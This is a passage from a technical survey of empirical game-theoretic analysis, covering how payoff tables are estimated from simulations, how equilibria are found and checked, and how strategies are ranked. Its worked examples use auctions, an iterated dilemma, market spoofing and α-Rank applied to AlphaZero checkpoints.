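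With moderate noise (a standard deviation of 3.75 million), information-gain search found better profiles than a simpler method that runs each profile it visits 30 times. When the standard deviation rose to 10 million, the simpler method did about as well. Information-gain search also beat an older method that chose runs by their expected value in confirming the current answer. The older method tended to sample profiles that were unlikely to change its answer, so it could get stuck on a poor answer.

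Such searches look for one good profile and give no guarantee about the rest of the table. *Progressive sampling* keeps the guarantee for the whole table. The program runs all the profiles in rounds, calculates an error margin for each payoff after every round, and stops sampling a payoff once it no longer needs to. Each check is another opportunity for error, so with ten rounds the worst case in the 18-payoff example rises from 1,316 runs per profile to 1,777.

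One reason to stop sampling a payoff is that its margin of error has reached the target. Cousins and colleagues found in their experiments that how many simulations this saves depends on how much the payoffs' variances differ. If all payoffs are equally noisy, they reach the target together and the program drops none of them early.

Another reason to stop simulating a strategy is that its regret is clearly too high for it to be part of an equilibrium. Areyan Viqueira, Cousins and Greenwald proposed this rule in 2020, claiming that it preserved the $2e$ and $4e$ guarantees for pure equilibria. *Regret Pruning for Learning Equilibria in Simulation-Based Games* (Mishra, Cousins and Greenwald, 2022) showed that it did not. In the paper's counterexample, one player has two strategies worth 2 and 1, and the target error is 0.2. In an early round the program estimates the worse strategy at 1.45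 and drops it, because the other looks far better. Later runs bring the estimate for the better strategy to 1.8. The worse strategy then has an estimated regret of 0.35, which is below $2e = 0.4$, so it passes as an approximate equilibrium. Its true regret is 1, above the promised limit of $4e = 0.8$. Every estimate stayed within its stated margin, so the failure came from comparing a crude early estimate with a more accurate later one, not from bad luck.

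Their corrected rules drop a strategy only when the lowest plausible value of its regret exceeds a safety margin. One of the rules also covers mixed equilibria, with a looser limit that allows a true mixed equilibrium a regret of up to $4e$ in the empirical game, instead of $2e$. In random two-player games with 40 strategies each, at small target errors, the rules for pure equilibria used less than half as many runs as dropping only well-estimated payoffs. The rule for mixed equilibria saved more than 40 per cent. These savings required separate error margins for each payoff. With one common margin for the whole table, dropping high-regret strategies took more runs than keeping them and using separate margins.

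### Working with very few runs

Progressive sampling still needs hundreds of runs per profile before it can drop anything. *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games* (Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik, 2026) starts from a much smaller simulation budget. It studies games between attackers and defenders of computer networks, where PSRO keeps adding policies and the payoff table keeps growing. The method simulates a few cells and predicts the others with neural networks trained on every payoff measured so far. It favours cells that the equilibrium depends on and whose predictions are uncertain, and it picks some at random in case a confident prediction is wrong.

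The usual $2e$ limit on regret is too loose to be useful for such a table, because $e$ is the error in the worst cell and the method deliberately leaves unimportant cells inaccurate. Lanier and colleagues prove a limit that weights each error by how often the opponent plays the corresponding strategy. Suppose the opponent plays A 90 per cent of the time, B 10 per cent and C never, and the payoffs in one of the player's rows are wrong by 0.01, 0.05 and 0.4 respectively. The weighted error is $0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.1 \times 0.05 = 0.014$. If the errors in the player's other rows are no larger, the player's regret is at most $2 \times 0.014 = 0.028$, while the usual limit is $2 \times 0.4 = 0.8$.

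The same reasoning gives the number of cells that matter. If the players have $n_1$ and $n_2$ strategies and the equilibrium uses $k_1$ and $k_2$ of them, it is enough to simulate

$$n_1k_2 + n_2k_1 - k_1k_2$$

cells, which are the ones reached when one player deviates. With 21 strategies each and two in use, that is 80 of 441 cells. In a version of Colonel Blotto where the equilibrium used 12 strategies on each side, it was 360 of 441, and there was little to save.

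The results also varied by game. Over twelve rounds of PSRO, simulating about 5 per cent of the table per round, the method used 256 simulated episodes, against 784 for filling in the whole table. In a game whose equilibrium used two strategies per side, its final regret was 0.024 of the payoff range, against 0.036 for the full table, but the difference was not statistically significant. In Colonel Blotto, the full table had the lower final regret, at 0.045 against 0.082. Progressive sampling dropped no payoffs at this budget. In a separate test with a hundred times the simulation budget of one full table, it dropped only 0.5 per cent of the payoffs in the first game and 6.1 per cent in Blotto. On two network-defence simulators, one of them with language-model agents that an attacker can hijack through planted instructions, the method had the lowest regret at the smallest budgets, but those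 tables were tiny, with at most 13 cells left to simulate.

Lanier and colleagues report that their new limits are four to six times tighter than the standard one, and write in their conclusion that the limits don't require the true payoffs. But they measured the improvement using formulas that contain the true payoff errors, in test games where those errors were known. An analyst without the true payoffs would use a separate certificate, computed by assuming that every unsimulated deviation earns the maximum possible payoff. The certificate is valid after any number of runs, provided that the cells the equilibrium uses have been simulated, but it stays loose until most of the relevant deviations have been simulated too.

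In *Simulation-Free PSRO*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) eliminate the payoff simulations. They calculate that in a four-player game with ten strategies each and 1,000 runs per profile, adding the latest strategies to the table takes about 3.4 million runs, while training a new policy takes about 10,000. Their method uses the results of the training games as payoff estimates. These are imprecise because the policy changes while it trains, but they are good enough to decide which old strategy to discard from a list of fixed length. The method may suit someone who wants a strong policy, but it doesn't suit an analyst who wants to know the game's equilibria, because it leaves no payoff table with a known error.

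When the total number of runs is limited, using more of them on each profile leaves fewer for testing new strategies. In the three-bidder auction, with the standard deviation of 20 assumed earlier, settling whether "everyone bids 0.5" is an equilibrium would take 640,000 runs, 320,000 for each of two profiles, to resolve a difference of about 0.1 in a bidder's earnings. Checking whether a bidder would gain by bidding 0.2 against two rivals at 0.3 takes one new profile, or 10,000 runs at the survey's rate, and could overturn the study's main conclusion that everyone bidding 0.3 is an equilibrium.

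## Finding equilibria, checking them and using them

Once the payoffs are estimated, the analyst looks for profiles in which no player would gain by switching strategy alone. In the three-bidder auction this takes a few minutes by hand. The analyst deletes any strategy that earns less than some other strategy whatever the rivals do, then checks the remaining strategies again, because one deletion can make another possible.

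Bidding 0.7 goes first. It earns less than bidding 0.5 against every pair of rivals, by at least 7.9. Bidding 0.5 survives the first pass because it beats 0.3 in two cases: against rivals at 0.5 and 0.7 (33.3 to 32.0) and against two rivals at 0.7 (29.9 to 28.0). Both cases need a rival who bids 0.7, and that rival would do better by bidding 0.5. Without 0.7, three cases remain:

| Rivals bid | Bidding 0.3 earns | Bidding 0.5 earns | Lead of 0.3 |
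|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 and 0.3 | 51.5 | 44.2 | 7.3 |
| 0.3 and 0.5 | 44.7 | 40.9 | 3.8 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 36.9 | 36.8 | 0.1 |

Bidding 0.3 does best in all three cases, which eliminates 0.5 too and leaves everyone bidding 0.3 as the only equilibrium. No mixed equilibrium exists either, because a best response never gives weight to a strategy that always does worse than another.

The sign of the 0.1 lead in the last row is uncertain. If the true difference were 0.1 the other way, the game would have two more equilibria, one where everyone bids 0.5 and a mixture in which each bidder chooses 0.3 with probability 0.013. The all-0.5 equilibrium would be fragile, because bidding 0.3 becomes the better choice again once each rival has more than a 1.3 per cent chance of bidding 0.3. For most purposes, this calculation removes the need for the hundreds of thousands of runs it would take to settle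 the sign.

Few tables can be solved by elimination alone. For symmetric games, analysts often search for equilibria with replicator dynamics, which starts from a mixture of strategies and repeatedly shifts probability towards those that earn more than the average. The search can cycle without settling, so Wellman and colleagues recommend running it from many starting points and keeping a second solver in reserve. Analysts check any candidate equilibrium by computing its regret.

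### Solving with part of the table

Confirming a candidate equilibrium requires simulating only that profile and the profiles in which one player switches strategy, and a single profitable switch is enough to refute it. Confirming "everyone bids 0.3", for example, requires three of the auction's ten profiles: the candidate itself and the two in which one bidder moves to 0.5 or 0.7. Finding the right candidate without simulating every profile is harder.

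*Minimum-regret-first search*, which Jordan and colleagues tested in 2008, keeps a running lower limit on the regret of each profile it has simulated. The limit is the largest gain from switching found so far. At each step the program takes the profile with the lowest limit and simulates one more switch away from it, preferring the kind of switch that has most often paid off. In the auction it might go like this:

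1. The program starts with everyone at 0.7, where each bidder earns 22.0.
2. It tries a switch by one bidder to 0.3, which earns 28.0. The starting profile therefore has a regret of at least 6.0, and the program moves on to the new one.
3. It switches a second bidder to 0.3, who earns 39.8 instead of 25.6.
4. It switches the third, who earns 51.5 instead of 28.9.
5. Everyone now bids 0.3. The program already knows that moving back to 0.7 earns only 28.9. It simulates a move to 0.5, which earns 44.2, and the equilibrium is confirmed.

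The search has simulated five profiles out of ten. How much it saves in larger games depends on how regular the payoffs are. Jordan and colleagues tried it on five-player games with random payoffs, counting only those that had a pure equilibrium. To confirm one, the program had to simulate an average of 53 per cent of the profiles with five strategies per player, and 37 per cent with ten. In four-player congestion games, it needed 0.15 per cent of 65,536 profiles, or about 98, which is only 37 more than it takes to check whether a single profile is an equilibrium. Wellman and colleagues write that the method typically needs only a small fraction of the profiles, which is true of the congestion games but not of the random ones. Simulated markets presumably fall somewhere in between.

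An older method by Sureka and Wurman lets players take turns moving to their best responses and keeps a list of profiles it may not revisit. It needed slightly fewer profiles than minimum-regret-first search in the congestion games. In the random games, minimum-regret-first search found low-regret profiles much earlier, which matters more to an analyst who will accept a close approximation.

Both methods look only for pure equilibria and treat each simulated payoff as exact. To find mixed equilibria, a program can search over *complete subgames*, which are sets of strategies whose every combination has been simulated. It solves each complete subgame, then simulates switches to strategies outside it. If no switch is profitable, the solution is confirmed. Otherwise, the program adds the best outside strategy to those the solution uses, simulates any missing combinations and solves again.

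Suppose the analyst starts with the strategies 0.5 and 0.7. These make four profiles, and the solution is that everyone bids 0.5. A bidder who switches to 0.3 earns 0.1 more, so this is not an equilibrium of the full game. The program then simulates the remaining profiles of 0.3 and 0.5 and finds a new solution, in which everyone bids 0.3. Switching to 0.7 brings no gain, so the program stops, having simulated eight profiles. But an analyst who ignores gains below 0.2, as someone with noisy data might, would accept "everyone bids 0.5" after five profiles. That analyst would report that each bidder earns 36.8, without having simulated the equilibrium in which each earns 51.5.

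The search can also get stuck. Wellman and colleagues describe a three-player game with strategies A, B and C in which A does well against B, B against C and C against A. The analyst has simulated every profile except the one where each player chooses a different strategy. Each pair of strategies forms a complete subgame, whose solution has everyone playing the stronger of the two, but a player would then gain by switching to the third strategy. Adding that strategy to the solution gives another pair that the program has already solved. The true equilibrium mixes all three strategies, and computing it requires the missing profile. The program therefore needs a fallback rule that extends some subgame at random, which in the worst case means simulating the whole table.

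### How much of the table an equilibrium needs

Computer scientists have asked how many cells a program must look up to find an equilibrium in the worst case, if each lookup gives the exact payoffs. For two players with $k$ strategies each and payoffs between 0 and 1, Fearnley, Gairing and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Equilibria of Games via Payoff Queries*, show that $2k-1$ lookups are enough to find a profile with a regret of at most 0.5. The program proceeds as follows:

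1. Pick any row, $r$. Look up all $k$ cells in it and find the column player's best response, $c$.
2. Look up the other $k-1$ cells in column $c$ and find the row player's best response, $r'$.
3. Have the column player choose $c$, and have the row player choose $r$ or $r'$ with equal probability.

The proof is short. The row player chooses $r$ half the time, and $c$ is the column player's best response to $r$. In the other half, the column player could gain at most 1 by switching, because payoffs lie between 0 and 1, so its regret is at most 0.5. The row player's regret is also at most 0.5, because it plays its best response, $r'$, half the time and loses at most 1 in the other half.

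If each player has 100 strategies, the program looks up 199 of the 10,000 cells. But the result is weak. If a win is worth 1 and a loss 0, a player with a regret of 0.5 might be winning half its games when it could win them all.

Getting regret below 0.5 takes far more lookups. Fearnley and Savani (2013) prove in *Finding Approximate Nash Equilibria of Bimatrix Games via Payoff Queries* that a program that makes no random choices must look up a fixed share of the table. For a regret of 0.4 the share is at least 5 per cent, so if each player has 1,000 strategies, the program needs at least 50,000 lookups, compared with 1,999 for a regret of 0.5.

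Their proof uses an imaginary opponent who fills in the table as the program looks at it. In each cell one player earns 1 and the other earns 0, so their payoffs add up to 1. In each column, the opponent lets the column player win the cells the program looks up until they make up 10 per cent of the column, and gives the rest to the row player. If the program looks up less than 5 per cent of the table, at least half the columns could still turn out to be ones where the column player always wins. The program can't give much weight to all of them, so the opponent picks one that the program's answer hardly uses and lets the column player win every cell in it. The column player could earn 1 by switching to that column, so if its regret is at most 0.4, it must already be earning at least 0.6. The row player wins at least 90 per cent of the cells in every other column, so it could earn nearly 0.9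 and must already be earning nearly 0.5. Those two payoffs add up to more than 1, which is impossible.

A program that chooses some lookups at random can reach a regret of about 0.38 with a number of lookups that grows only slightly faster than $k$. In zero-sum games, such a program can reach any fixed level of regret with the same growth in lookups.

Fearnley and colleagues prove that the program may need all $k^2$ cells to find an exact equilibrium. Their example is a version of matching pennies, where the row player wins 1 from the column player if they choose the same option and loses 1 otherwise. With two options, each player chooses each option half the time in equilibrium. If the row player's prize for matching on heads rises from 1 to 1.1, both players' probability of choosing heads falls to 0.488. Every cell affects the equilibrium in this way, including when there are $k$ options,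 so a program that skips one cannot compute the exact mixture.

The example depends on the equilibrium using every strategy. When an equilibrium uses only a few strategies, most of the table is irrelevant. In the cell counts by Lanier and colleagues, for example, 80 of 441 cells were enough. In any case, simulated payoffs are never exact, so an analyst has little reason to simulate the last cells.

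### More than one equilibrium

A solver that returns one equilibrium does not show how many others exist. The two-policy table for the ten-round dilemma has three equilibria, in which each player's payoff is 30 (both choose tit for tat), 10 (both always defect) or about 10.2 (both mix the two). Averaging these payoffs would be a mistake, because no equilibrium gives each player a payoff near the average of 16.7.

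Advising each player to "play an equilibrium strategy" also isn't safe. If one player follows the cooperative equilibrium and the other the defecting one, they earn 9 and 14, and the first player would do better by switching. This can't happen in two-player zero-sum games, because all their equilibria give a player the same payoff, and any equilibrium strategy for one player is a best response to any equilibrium strategy for the other. That is partly why results for Go and poker are easier to interpret than results for markets.

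A write-up should list every equilibrium found, with its mixture, payoffs and regret. It should also say which candidates remain unconfirmed and how the search was done, since fifty random starting points that all lead to one equilibrium are better evidence than a single start. It should give quantities such as prices or total earnings as a range across the equilibria. If the analyst needs to pick one equilibrium, they should fix the rule before anyone sees which choice favours the conclusion. Common choices are the equilibrium that spreads its probability most evenly and the one that gives the players the highest payoffs, and in the dilemma these can lead to very different predictions.

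### Ranking strategies

Developers often want to know which strategy is best, but the one with the highest average score may not be. In the auction, adding near-copies of the strategy that bids 0.7 was enough to put bidding 0.5 ahead of bidding 0.3, although no sensible rival bids 0.7.

The alternative is the score that Li and Wellman used for training methods, which is the loss from choosing strategy $s$ while everyone else plays an equilibrium $\sigma^*$:

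$$\max_{s'} u_i(s', \sigma^*_{-i}) - u_i(s, \sigma^*_{-i}).$$

In the auction, bidding 0.3 scores 0, bidding 0.5 scores 7.3 and bidding 0.7 scores 22.6. Adding copies of 0.7 doesn't change these scores, because the equilibrium opponents never bid 0.7. The weakness of this method is that a game with several equilibria has several rankings. In the ten-round dilemma, tit for tat loses nothing and always defecting loses 16 if the opponent plays tit for tat, but tit for tat loses 1 and always defecting loses nothing if the opponent always defects.

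*Nash averaging*, which Balduzzi and colleagues proposed in 2018, selects the equilibrium that spreads its probability most evenly. It applies only to two-player zero-sum games. Suppose agent A always beats B, B always beats C and C always beats A, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Each agent's total score is zero. Adding an exact copy of C raises B's total to 1, because B beats both copies and loses only to A, and lowers A's to −1, because A loses to both copies. Nash averaging gives A and B a weight of 1/3 each and splits the remaining 1/3 between the two copies of C. Every agent scores zero against this mixture, as each did against the equal mixture of A, B and C before the copy was added.

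Outside zero-sum games, a copy can change which equilibrium the selection rule picks. Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Deviation Ratings*, get round this by using a looser kind of equilibrium. Imagine a referee who draws a whole profile from a published probability distribution and tells each player what to do. Before the draw, each player can agree to follow the referee or commit to one strategy regardless. If nobody gains by committing, the distribution is a *coarse correlated equilibrium*. The rating of strategy $s$ for player $i$ is the expected gain from committing to it,

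$$r_i(s) = \sum_a \sigma(a)\,\big[u_i(s, a_{-i}) - u_i(a)\big],$$

where $\sigma(a)$ is the probability that the referee draws profile $a$. In equilibrium no rating is above zero. Many distributions qualify, so the method looks for one that makes the largest rating as low as possible, fixes the ratings that can't go lower, and repeats the step for the rest. Each step is a linear program, a kind of optimisation problem that standard software solves quickly.

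The ten-round dilemma is small enough to solve by hand. Suppose the referee tells both players to use tit for tat with probability $x$ and tells both to always defect otherwise. A player who commits to tit for tat loses 1 whenever the referee would have told both to defect, so tit for tat's rating is $-(1-x)$. A player who commits to always defecting loses 16 whenever the referee would have told both to use tit for tat, so that strategy's rating is $-16x$. The larger rating is lowest when the two are equal, at $x = 1/17$, where both strategies get −0.94. Telling the players to use different strategies would only raise the ratings.

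Adding a copy of a strategy cannot change the outcome. The copy adds a commitment with exactly the same payoff as the original, and the referee can divide probability between the two without changing anyone's gains. The proof covers exact copies and exact mixtures of listed strategies. In an empirical game, two copies of one policy will have slightly different estimated payoffs, so the result holds only approximately.

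Marris and colleagues demonstrate deviation ratings on a variant of rock-paper-scissors with uneven payoffs and a penalty for making the same choice. They add the game's equilibrium mixture as a fourth strategy. Ranking by average score puts rock first and the equilibrium mixture third, while deviation ratings are equal for all four. When they added many strategies close to paper, ranking by average score favoured scissors, but the deviation ratings still tied.

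They also applied it to language models, using August 2024 results from LiveBench, a benchmark with 18 tasks. In their three-player game, two players each choose a model and the third chooses a task. Each model player earns its model's score on the task minus the other model's score. The task player earns the size of that difference, so it prefers tasks that separate the models. Four models tied for first place: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each stood out on different tasks. Gemini, for example, stood out on summarising.

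A tie like this is a fair description when no model is best at everything, but it doesn't much help someone choose which one to buy. The dilemma shows another limit. Marris and colleagues defend their choice of equilibrium partly by arguing that strict equilibria tend to have high payoffs, yet in the dilemma their equilibrium puts 16/17 of the weight on both players defecting. The ratings can show that each of two strategies does well when the other players also use it, but not which of the two the players will end up using. The α-Rank method answers that question with a model of evolution, which the next section covers along with other dynamics.

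### Comparing rules

An auctioneer or regulator considering a rule change needs to know how the players will respond. An estimate that holds their strategies fixed can be wrong. Suppose an auctioneer considers admitting five bidders instead of three. With five, a bidder gains by moving up alone from 0.3 to 0.5, and a second who follows gains even more, earning 36.3 instead of 32.0. Bids would rise, so an estimate based on the old strategies would understate the auctioneer's revenue.

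*Empirical mechanism design* estimates and solves a separate empirical game under each set of rules and compares the solutions. Vorobeychik, Kiekintveld and Wellman (2006) first used the name in *Empirical mechanism design*, a study of the Trading Agent Competition's supply-chain game. Programs in that game had been buying far more components than the organisers intended, and several rule changes had not discouraged this enough. The study examined whether a higher storage charge would have worked. The researchers estimated and solved a game at each of several charges, whereas the tournament could only have tested one charge at a time, with real entrants. Purchases fell as the charge rose, but probably no charge they considered reasonable would have solved the problem.

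Later studies used the same approach to examine reserve prices in advertising auctions and the time between trading rounds in financial markets. Other studies used a search program to propose which rules to try next, which helps when several settings need adjusting at once.

The same design can measure the harm that one participant does. *Spoofing the Limit Order Book* (Wang, Hoang and colleagues, 2021) studied spoofing, which means placing orders one doesn't intend to fill, to mislead other traders. Some simulated traders ignored the order book, the list of outstanding offers to buy and sell. Others used it to predict prices, which made them possible victims. The researchers set up 18 markets that differed in the number of traders and in how much prices and information fluctuated, and solved each with and without a spoofer, making 36 games.

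The traders who learned from the order book made prices more accurate and increased the total gains from trade, but they also made manipulation possible. A spoofer could mislead them, distort prices and reduce those gains. In an earlier version of the study, Wang and Wellman found that fewer traders used the order book once everyone had adjusted to the spoofer, but some still did, so spoofing continued to work. A study with fixed strategies would have missed this adjustment and misjudged the damage. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found spoofing much less profitable, and much less harmful to others, in simulated markets with high liquidity, where it is easy to trade without moving the price.

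When a study compares two sets of rules and either game has several equilibria, the result can depend on which equilibrium the solver returns, so the analyst should compare the range of equilibrium outcomes under each set. The list of strategies may also suit one set of rules better than the other. Programs written for a tournament with cheap storage may include none that would do well when storage is expensive, and the study would then understate how far a higher charge could change behaviour. Extending the list separately under each set of rules reduces this risk.

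### What an equilibrium on a short list allows one to say

The auction table supports the claim that if three bidders all bid 0.3, none would gain by switching alone to 0.5 or 0.7, allowing for sampling error. The separate test of 0.4 supports the same claim for that fraction. The table doesn't show that bidders will bid 0.3, because it contains nothing about how they would arrive at that bid, or that 0.3 is the best fraction, because nobody has simulated 0.2. Wellman and colleagues acknowledge that there is little theory connecting the solution of a restricted game to that of the base game, except in the limit as the list of strategies grows, so confidence has to come from experiments.

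Refutations are much stronger. When everyone bids 0.7, a bidder who switches to 0.5 gains 7.9. The auction's rules allow that switch, so the gain remains however many strategies the analyst adds. Everyone bidding 0.7 is therefore not an equilibrium of the full auction, unless the estimated gain is due to sampling error.

A strategy that has been eliminated may not stay eliminated when a new one is added. Bidding 0.7 earns less than bidding 0.5 against every pair of rivals drawn from the three listed fractions, but it might earn more against rivals who bid 0.6. An analyst who adds a strategy should therefore retest the ones eliminated earlier.

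## What the payoff table says about learning and population dynamics

No bidder can gain by being the only one to leave an equilibrium, but bidders might never reach one. To forecast their behavior over time, the analyst has to assume a rule for how players change strategy. EGTA usually uses the replicator dynamics, which come from evolutionary biology. Finding equilibria requires only the points where these dynamics settle, while forecasting also requires the path to them.

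### The replicator equation

Suppose the members of a large population each use one listed strategy and meet opponents at random. Write $x_i$ for the share using strategy $i$ and $f_i(x)$ for its *fitness*, the payoff it earns on average against opponents drawn from that population. The replicator equation is

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = x_i\,\big[f_i(x) - \bar f(x)\big], \qquad \bar f(x) = \sum_j x_j f_j(x).$$

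A strategy that nobody uses stays at zero, however well it would do.

The analyst computes fitness from the heuristic payoff table. For strategy $j$, take each row $k$ in which at least one of the $n$ players uses $j$, set that player aside, and work out the chance of drawing the other $n-1$ from the population. If $N_{kl}$ is the number of players using strategy $l$ in row $k$, and $U_{kj}$ is the payoff to $j$ there, then

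$$f_j(x) = \sum_{k:\,N_{kj}>0} \frac{(n-1)!}{(N_{kj}-1)!\,\prod_{l\neq j} N_{kl}!}\; x_j^{N_{kj}-1} \prod_{l \neq j} x_l^{N_{kl}}\; U_{kj}.$$

If half the population in the three-bidder auction bids 0.3 and half bids 0.5, a bidder meets two rivals bidding 0.3 a quarter of the time, one of each half the time, and two bidding 0.5 a quarter of the time. Bidding 0.3 then earns 0.25 × 51.5 + 0.5 × 44.7 + 0.25 × 36.9 = 44.5, and bidding 0.5 earns 40.7. The population average is 42.6, so the share bidding 0.3 grows. The unit of time is arbitrary, and doubling every payoff would double the speed of the change without altering its path.

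In the ten-round dilemma, if a share $x$ of the population uses tit for tat and the rest always defect, tit for tat earns $9 + 21x$ and always defecting earns $10 + 4x$. The equation becomes

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x(1-x)(17x - 1).$$

Tit for tat spreads from any starting share above 1/17 (about 5.9 per cent) and dies out from any share below it. Its *basin of attraction*, the set of starting shares from which it takes over, therefore covers 16/17 of the possible shares. The deviation ratings in the previous section came from an equilibrium that put 16/17 of its weight on both players defecting, so the two methods favour opposite outcomes from the same four payoffs. The size of a basin gives the probability of an outcome only if every starting share is equally likely. A population that has always defected starts with no tit for tat, and a few newcomers who play it will not raise its share above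 1/17.

Tit for tat needs a larger share of a small population to earn more than always defecting, because a tit-for-tat player cannot meet itself and so faces slightly fewer cooperators than a defector does. In a population of 100, it needs eight members, rather than the six given by the formula for a large population.

### Basins in the 2002 study, and the perturbation test

In 2002, the IBM group used replicator dynamics to judge which of several equilibria a market was likely to reach. Sellers in its pricing game chose among three pricing rules, including a fixed rule derived from game theory and a learner that minimises regret, meaning how much more it could have earned in the past by pricing differently. With five sellers, the game had three equilibria, and the regret-minimising learner had the larger basin of attraction. With 20 sellers, it had only one equilibrium, in which the fixed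 rule had 98.6 per cent of the weight.

An adviser who studied a market of five sellers would therefore have recommended the wrong program for a market of twenty. The result also involves two levels of adaptation. The learner changes its prices within a run, while the replicator equation describes how sellers change programs between runs.

The group's other game was a double auction, in which buyers and sellers both make offers. It had 20 traders and three trading rules, and it also had three equilibria. The researchers then tested the effect of improving one of the rules by raising its payoffs by 5 per cent and recomputing the flow, without running new simulations. This changed the likely outcome.

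This *perturbation test* takes little computation because it reuses the table. In the dilemma, raising both of tit for tat's payoffs by 5 per cent lowers the share it needs to spread from 5.9 to 3.0 per cent. Raising both payoffs for always defecting by 5 per cent instead increases that share to 8.9 per cent. If tit for tat's payoffs rose by just over 11 per cent, it would earn more than 10 against a defector and would spread from any starting share. The threshold is sensitive because it depends on the gap between 9 and 10, the smallest difference in the table.

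The test has two uses. If a perturbation no larger than the sampling error changes the outcome, the analyst needs more runs. If a modest improvement would let a rule take over the market, the rule is worth improving. But a real improvement would not raise every payoff by the same percentage, and in an auction part of the gain would come out of other traders' earnings, so the improved rule needs its own simulations before anyone relies on the forecast. Wellman and colleagues recount that Phelps and co-authors later extended the second use by searching automatically for new trading strategies, scoring each by the size of its basin.

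### A six-trader auction, and a mistake in computing fitness

Kaisers (2008), in *Games and Learning in Auctions*, simulated six traders in a clearing-house auction, which collects everyone's offers and then sets a single price. The traders chose among three published programs:

- ZIP keeps a profit margin and adjusts it after seeing which offers succeed.
- GD makes the offer with the highest expected profit, judged from past offers.
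- MRE learns by reinforcement which prices pay.

Each trader earns 99 if all six use ZIP and 79 if all six use GD. Under replicator dynamics, 26.0 per cent of starting mixtures nevertheless end with everyone using GD, because a lone ZIP trader among five GD traders earns only 56. The other starting mixtures end at 82 per cent ZIP and 18 per cent MRE.

*Auction Analysis by Normal Form Game Approximation*, a related paper by Kaisers, Tuyls and colleagues, compressed the table's 84 payoff entries into a two-player matrix with nine, fitted in two ways. The all-GD basin hardly changed, at 26.2 and 27.3 per cent, but the other resting point moved to everyone using ZIP in one version and to about 72 per cent ZIP in the other. ZIP and MRE earn nearly the same where both are common, so a small error in the payoffs greatly changes the balance between them.

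Both works compute fitness with an incorrect formula. It weights each row by the chance that $n$ players drawn from the population would form it, drops the rows without strategy $j$, and averages the payoffs to $j$ in the rest. Wellman and colleagues list this formula as an alternative to the one above, but the two are not equivalent. The incorrect one averages over the games in which $j$ appears instead of over the players who use $j$. A game with one tit-for-tat player therefore counts as much as a game with two, which overstates how often tit-for-tat players meet defectors. In the dilemma, this error raises the threshold from 1/17 to 1/5.

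The error is smaller with six traders, though still visible. In a population of only ZIP and GD traders, ZIP gains share once it makes up 45 per cent of the population by the correct formula, and 49 per cent by the incorrect one. The reported basin of 26.0 per cent for GD is therefore probably somewhat too large. Multiplying each row's weight by the number of players using the strategy corrects the formula.

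### α-Rank

A researcher can draw the replicator flow for three or four strategies, but not for fifty. The flow may not settle either. In rock-paper-scissors, it circles the equilibrium without reaching it. Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2019), in *α-Rank*, point out that two-player games with three or more strategies can even produce chaotic paths, and they propose ranking strategies by how much time an evolving population spends on them. α-Rank works as follows:

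1. Give each player in the game its own population of $m$ members, all using the same strategy.
2. Let one member of one population switch to another strategy at random. Members then copy one another, and copy higher earners more often.
3. Assume that such switches are so rare that the newcomer's strategy either takes over its population or vanishes before the next switch.
4. Record the profile that results and repeat.

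If the newcomer's strategy earns $\Delta$ more than the resident one, it takes over with probability

$$\rho = \frac{1-e^{-\alpha\Delta}}{1-e^{-m\alpha\Delta}},$$

or $1/m$ if $\Delta = 0$. The parameter $\alpha$ sets how strongly payoffs affect copying. With 50 members and $\alpha = 0.1$, a newcomer who earns 1 more takes over 9.6 per cent of the time, one who earns the same 2 per cent of the time, and one who earns 1 less 0.07 per cent of the time. The process is a Markov chain, meaning that the next profile depends only on the current one. Because any profile can eventually follow any other, the chain has a unique long-run share of time for each, and those shares are the scores. The analyst raises $\alpha$ until the ranking stops changing.

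In the dilemma, the result depends on which version of the method the analyst uses. With one population for each player, a newcomer loses 1 by leaving mutual defection and 16 by leaving mutual tit for tat, so the chain leaves defection far more easily and spends almost all its time on tit for tat. For symmetric two-player games, researchers often use a single population instead. This version scores the newcomer and the resident only by what they earn against each other, which leaves out the 30 that tit for tat earns against itself. Always defecting earns 14 and tit for tat earns 9, so the chain spends almost all its time on defection.

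That omission does no harm when the payoffs are chances of winning, because a program always wins half its games against a copy of itself. The researchers applied α-Rank to 56 checkpoints of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and other board games, using how often each beat the others at chess. The top scores were:

| Share of training completed | Score |
|---|---|
| 99.4% | 0.39 |
| 93.9% | 0.22 |
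| 98.7% | 0.19 |
| 94.7% | 0.14 |
| 86.4% | 0.05 |
| 88.8% | 0.01 |

Late checkpoints dominate the ranking, but the order does not follow training time. The checkpoint at 86.4 per cent of training ranks above dozens of others, including several later ones. A developer who kept only the final version would miss that. However, when $\alpha$ is large, the chain depends mostly on which of two checkpoints wins more often and hardly on the margin. An estimated lead of 50.1 to 49.9 can then count almost as much as one of 90 to 10, so sampling error can reorder checkpoints of similar strength.

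*Ranking Joint Policies in Dynamic Games using Evolutionary Dynamics* (Koliou and Vouros, 2025) applies α-Rank to pairs of policies for a multi-stage game. Two players colour the blocks of a grid so that neighbouring blocks have different colours, while the game uncovers hidden blocks at random. Koliou and Vouros trained eleven neural-network policies, each without a partner. Most got a bonus for a style of play, such as using warm colours or choosing small blocks. Koliou and Vouros then simulated every pair 5,000 times, scoring only how well the players followed the rules.

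The top-ranked pair is a player who prefers warm colours and small blocks and one who prefers cool colours and large blocks. It scored 0.42 at $\alpha = 2$ and close to 1 at higher values of $\alpha$. This makes sense, since the two rarely want the same block or colour.

Koliou and Vouros report that the table's only Nash equilibria are a different pair and its mirror image, neither of which ranks in the top six. Their explanation, that Nash equilibrium ignores long-run interaction, cannot be right, because their graph of the chain shows no move leading away from the top pair. If neither player gains by switching, the pair is a Nash equilibrium by definition, so either the list of equilibria or the ranking contains an error. The mirror image of the top pair is also missing from the top six, even though the two players are interchangeable. Sampling error may be part of the cause, because the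 first player's best and worst strategies differ by only 0.05 in average payoff (3.18 against 3.13).

### What connects these flows to learning programs

The replicator equation has a second reading, in which $x_i$ is the probability that a single player chooses strategy $i$. A simple learning rule, which the economist John Cross took from psychology in 1973, follows the equation on average. After each game, the learner moves its probabilities towards the strategy it just played, by an amount proportional to the payoff. If it played $i$ and earned $u$, on a scale from 0 to 1, it updates

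$$x_i \leftarrow x_i + \theta u\,(1-x_i), \qquad x_j \leftarrow x_j - \theta u\,x_j \ \text{ for every other } j,$$

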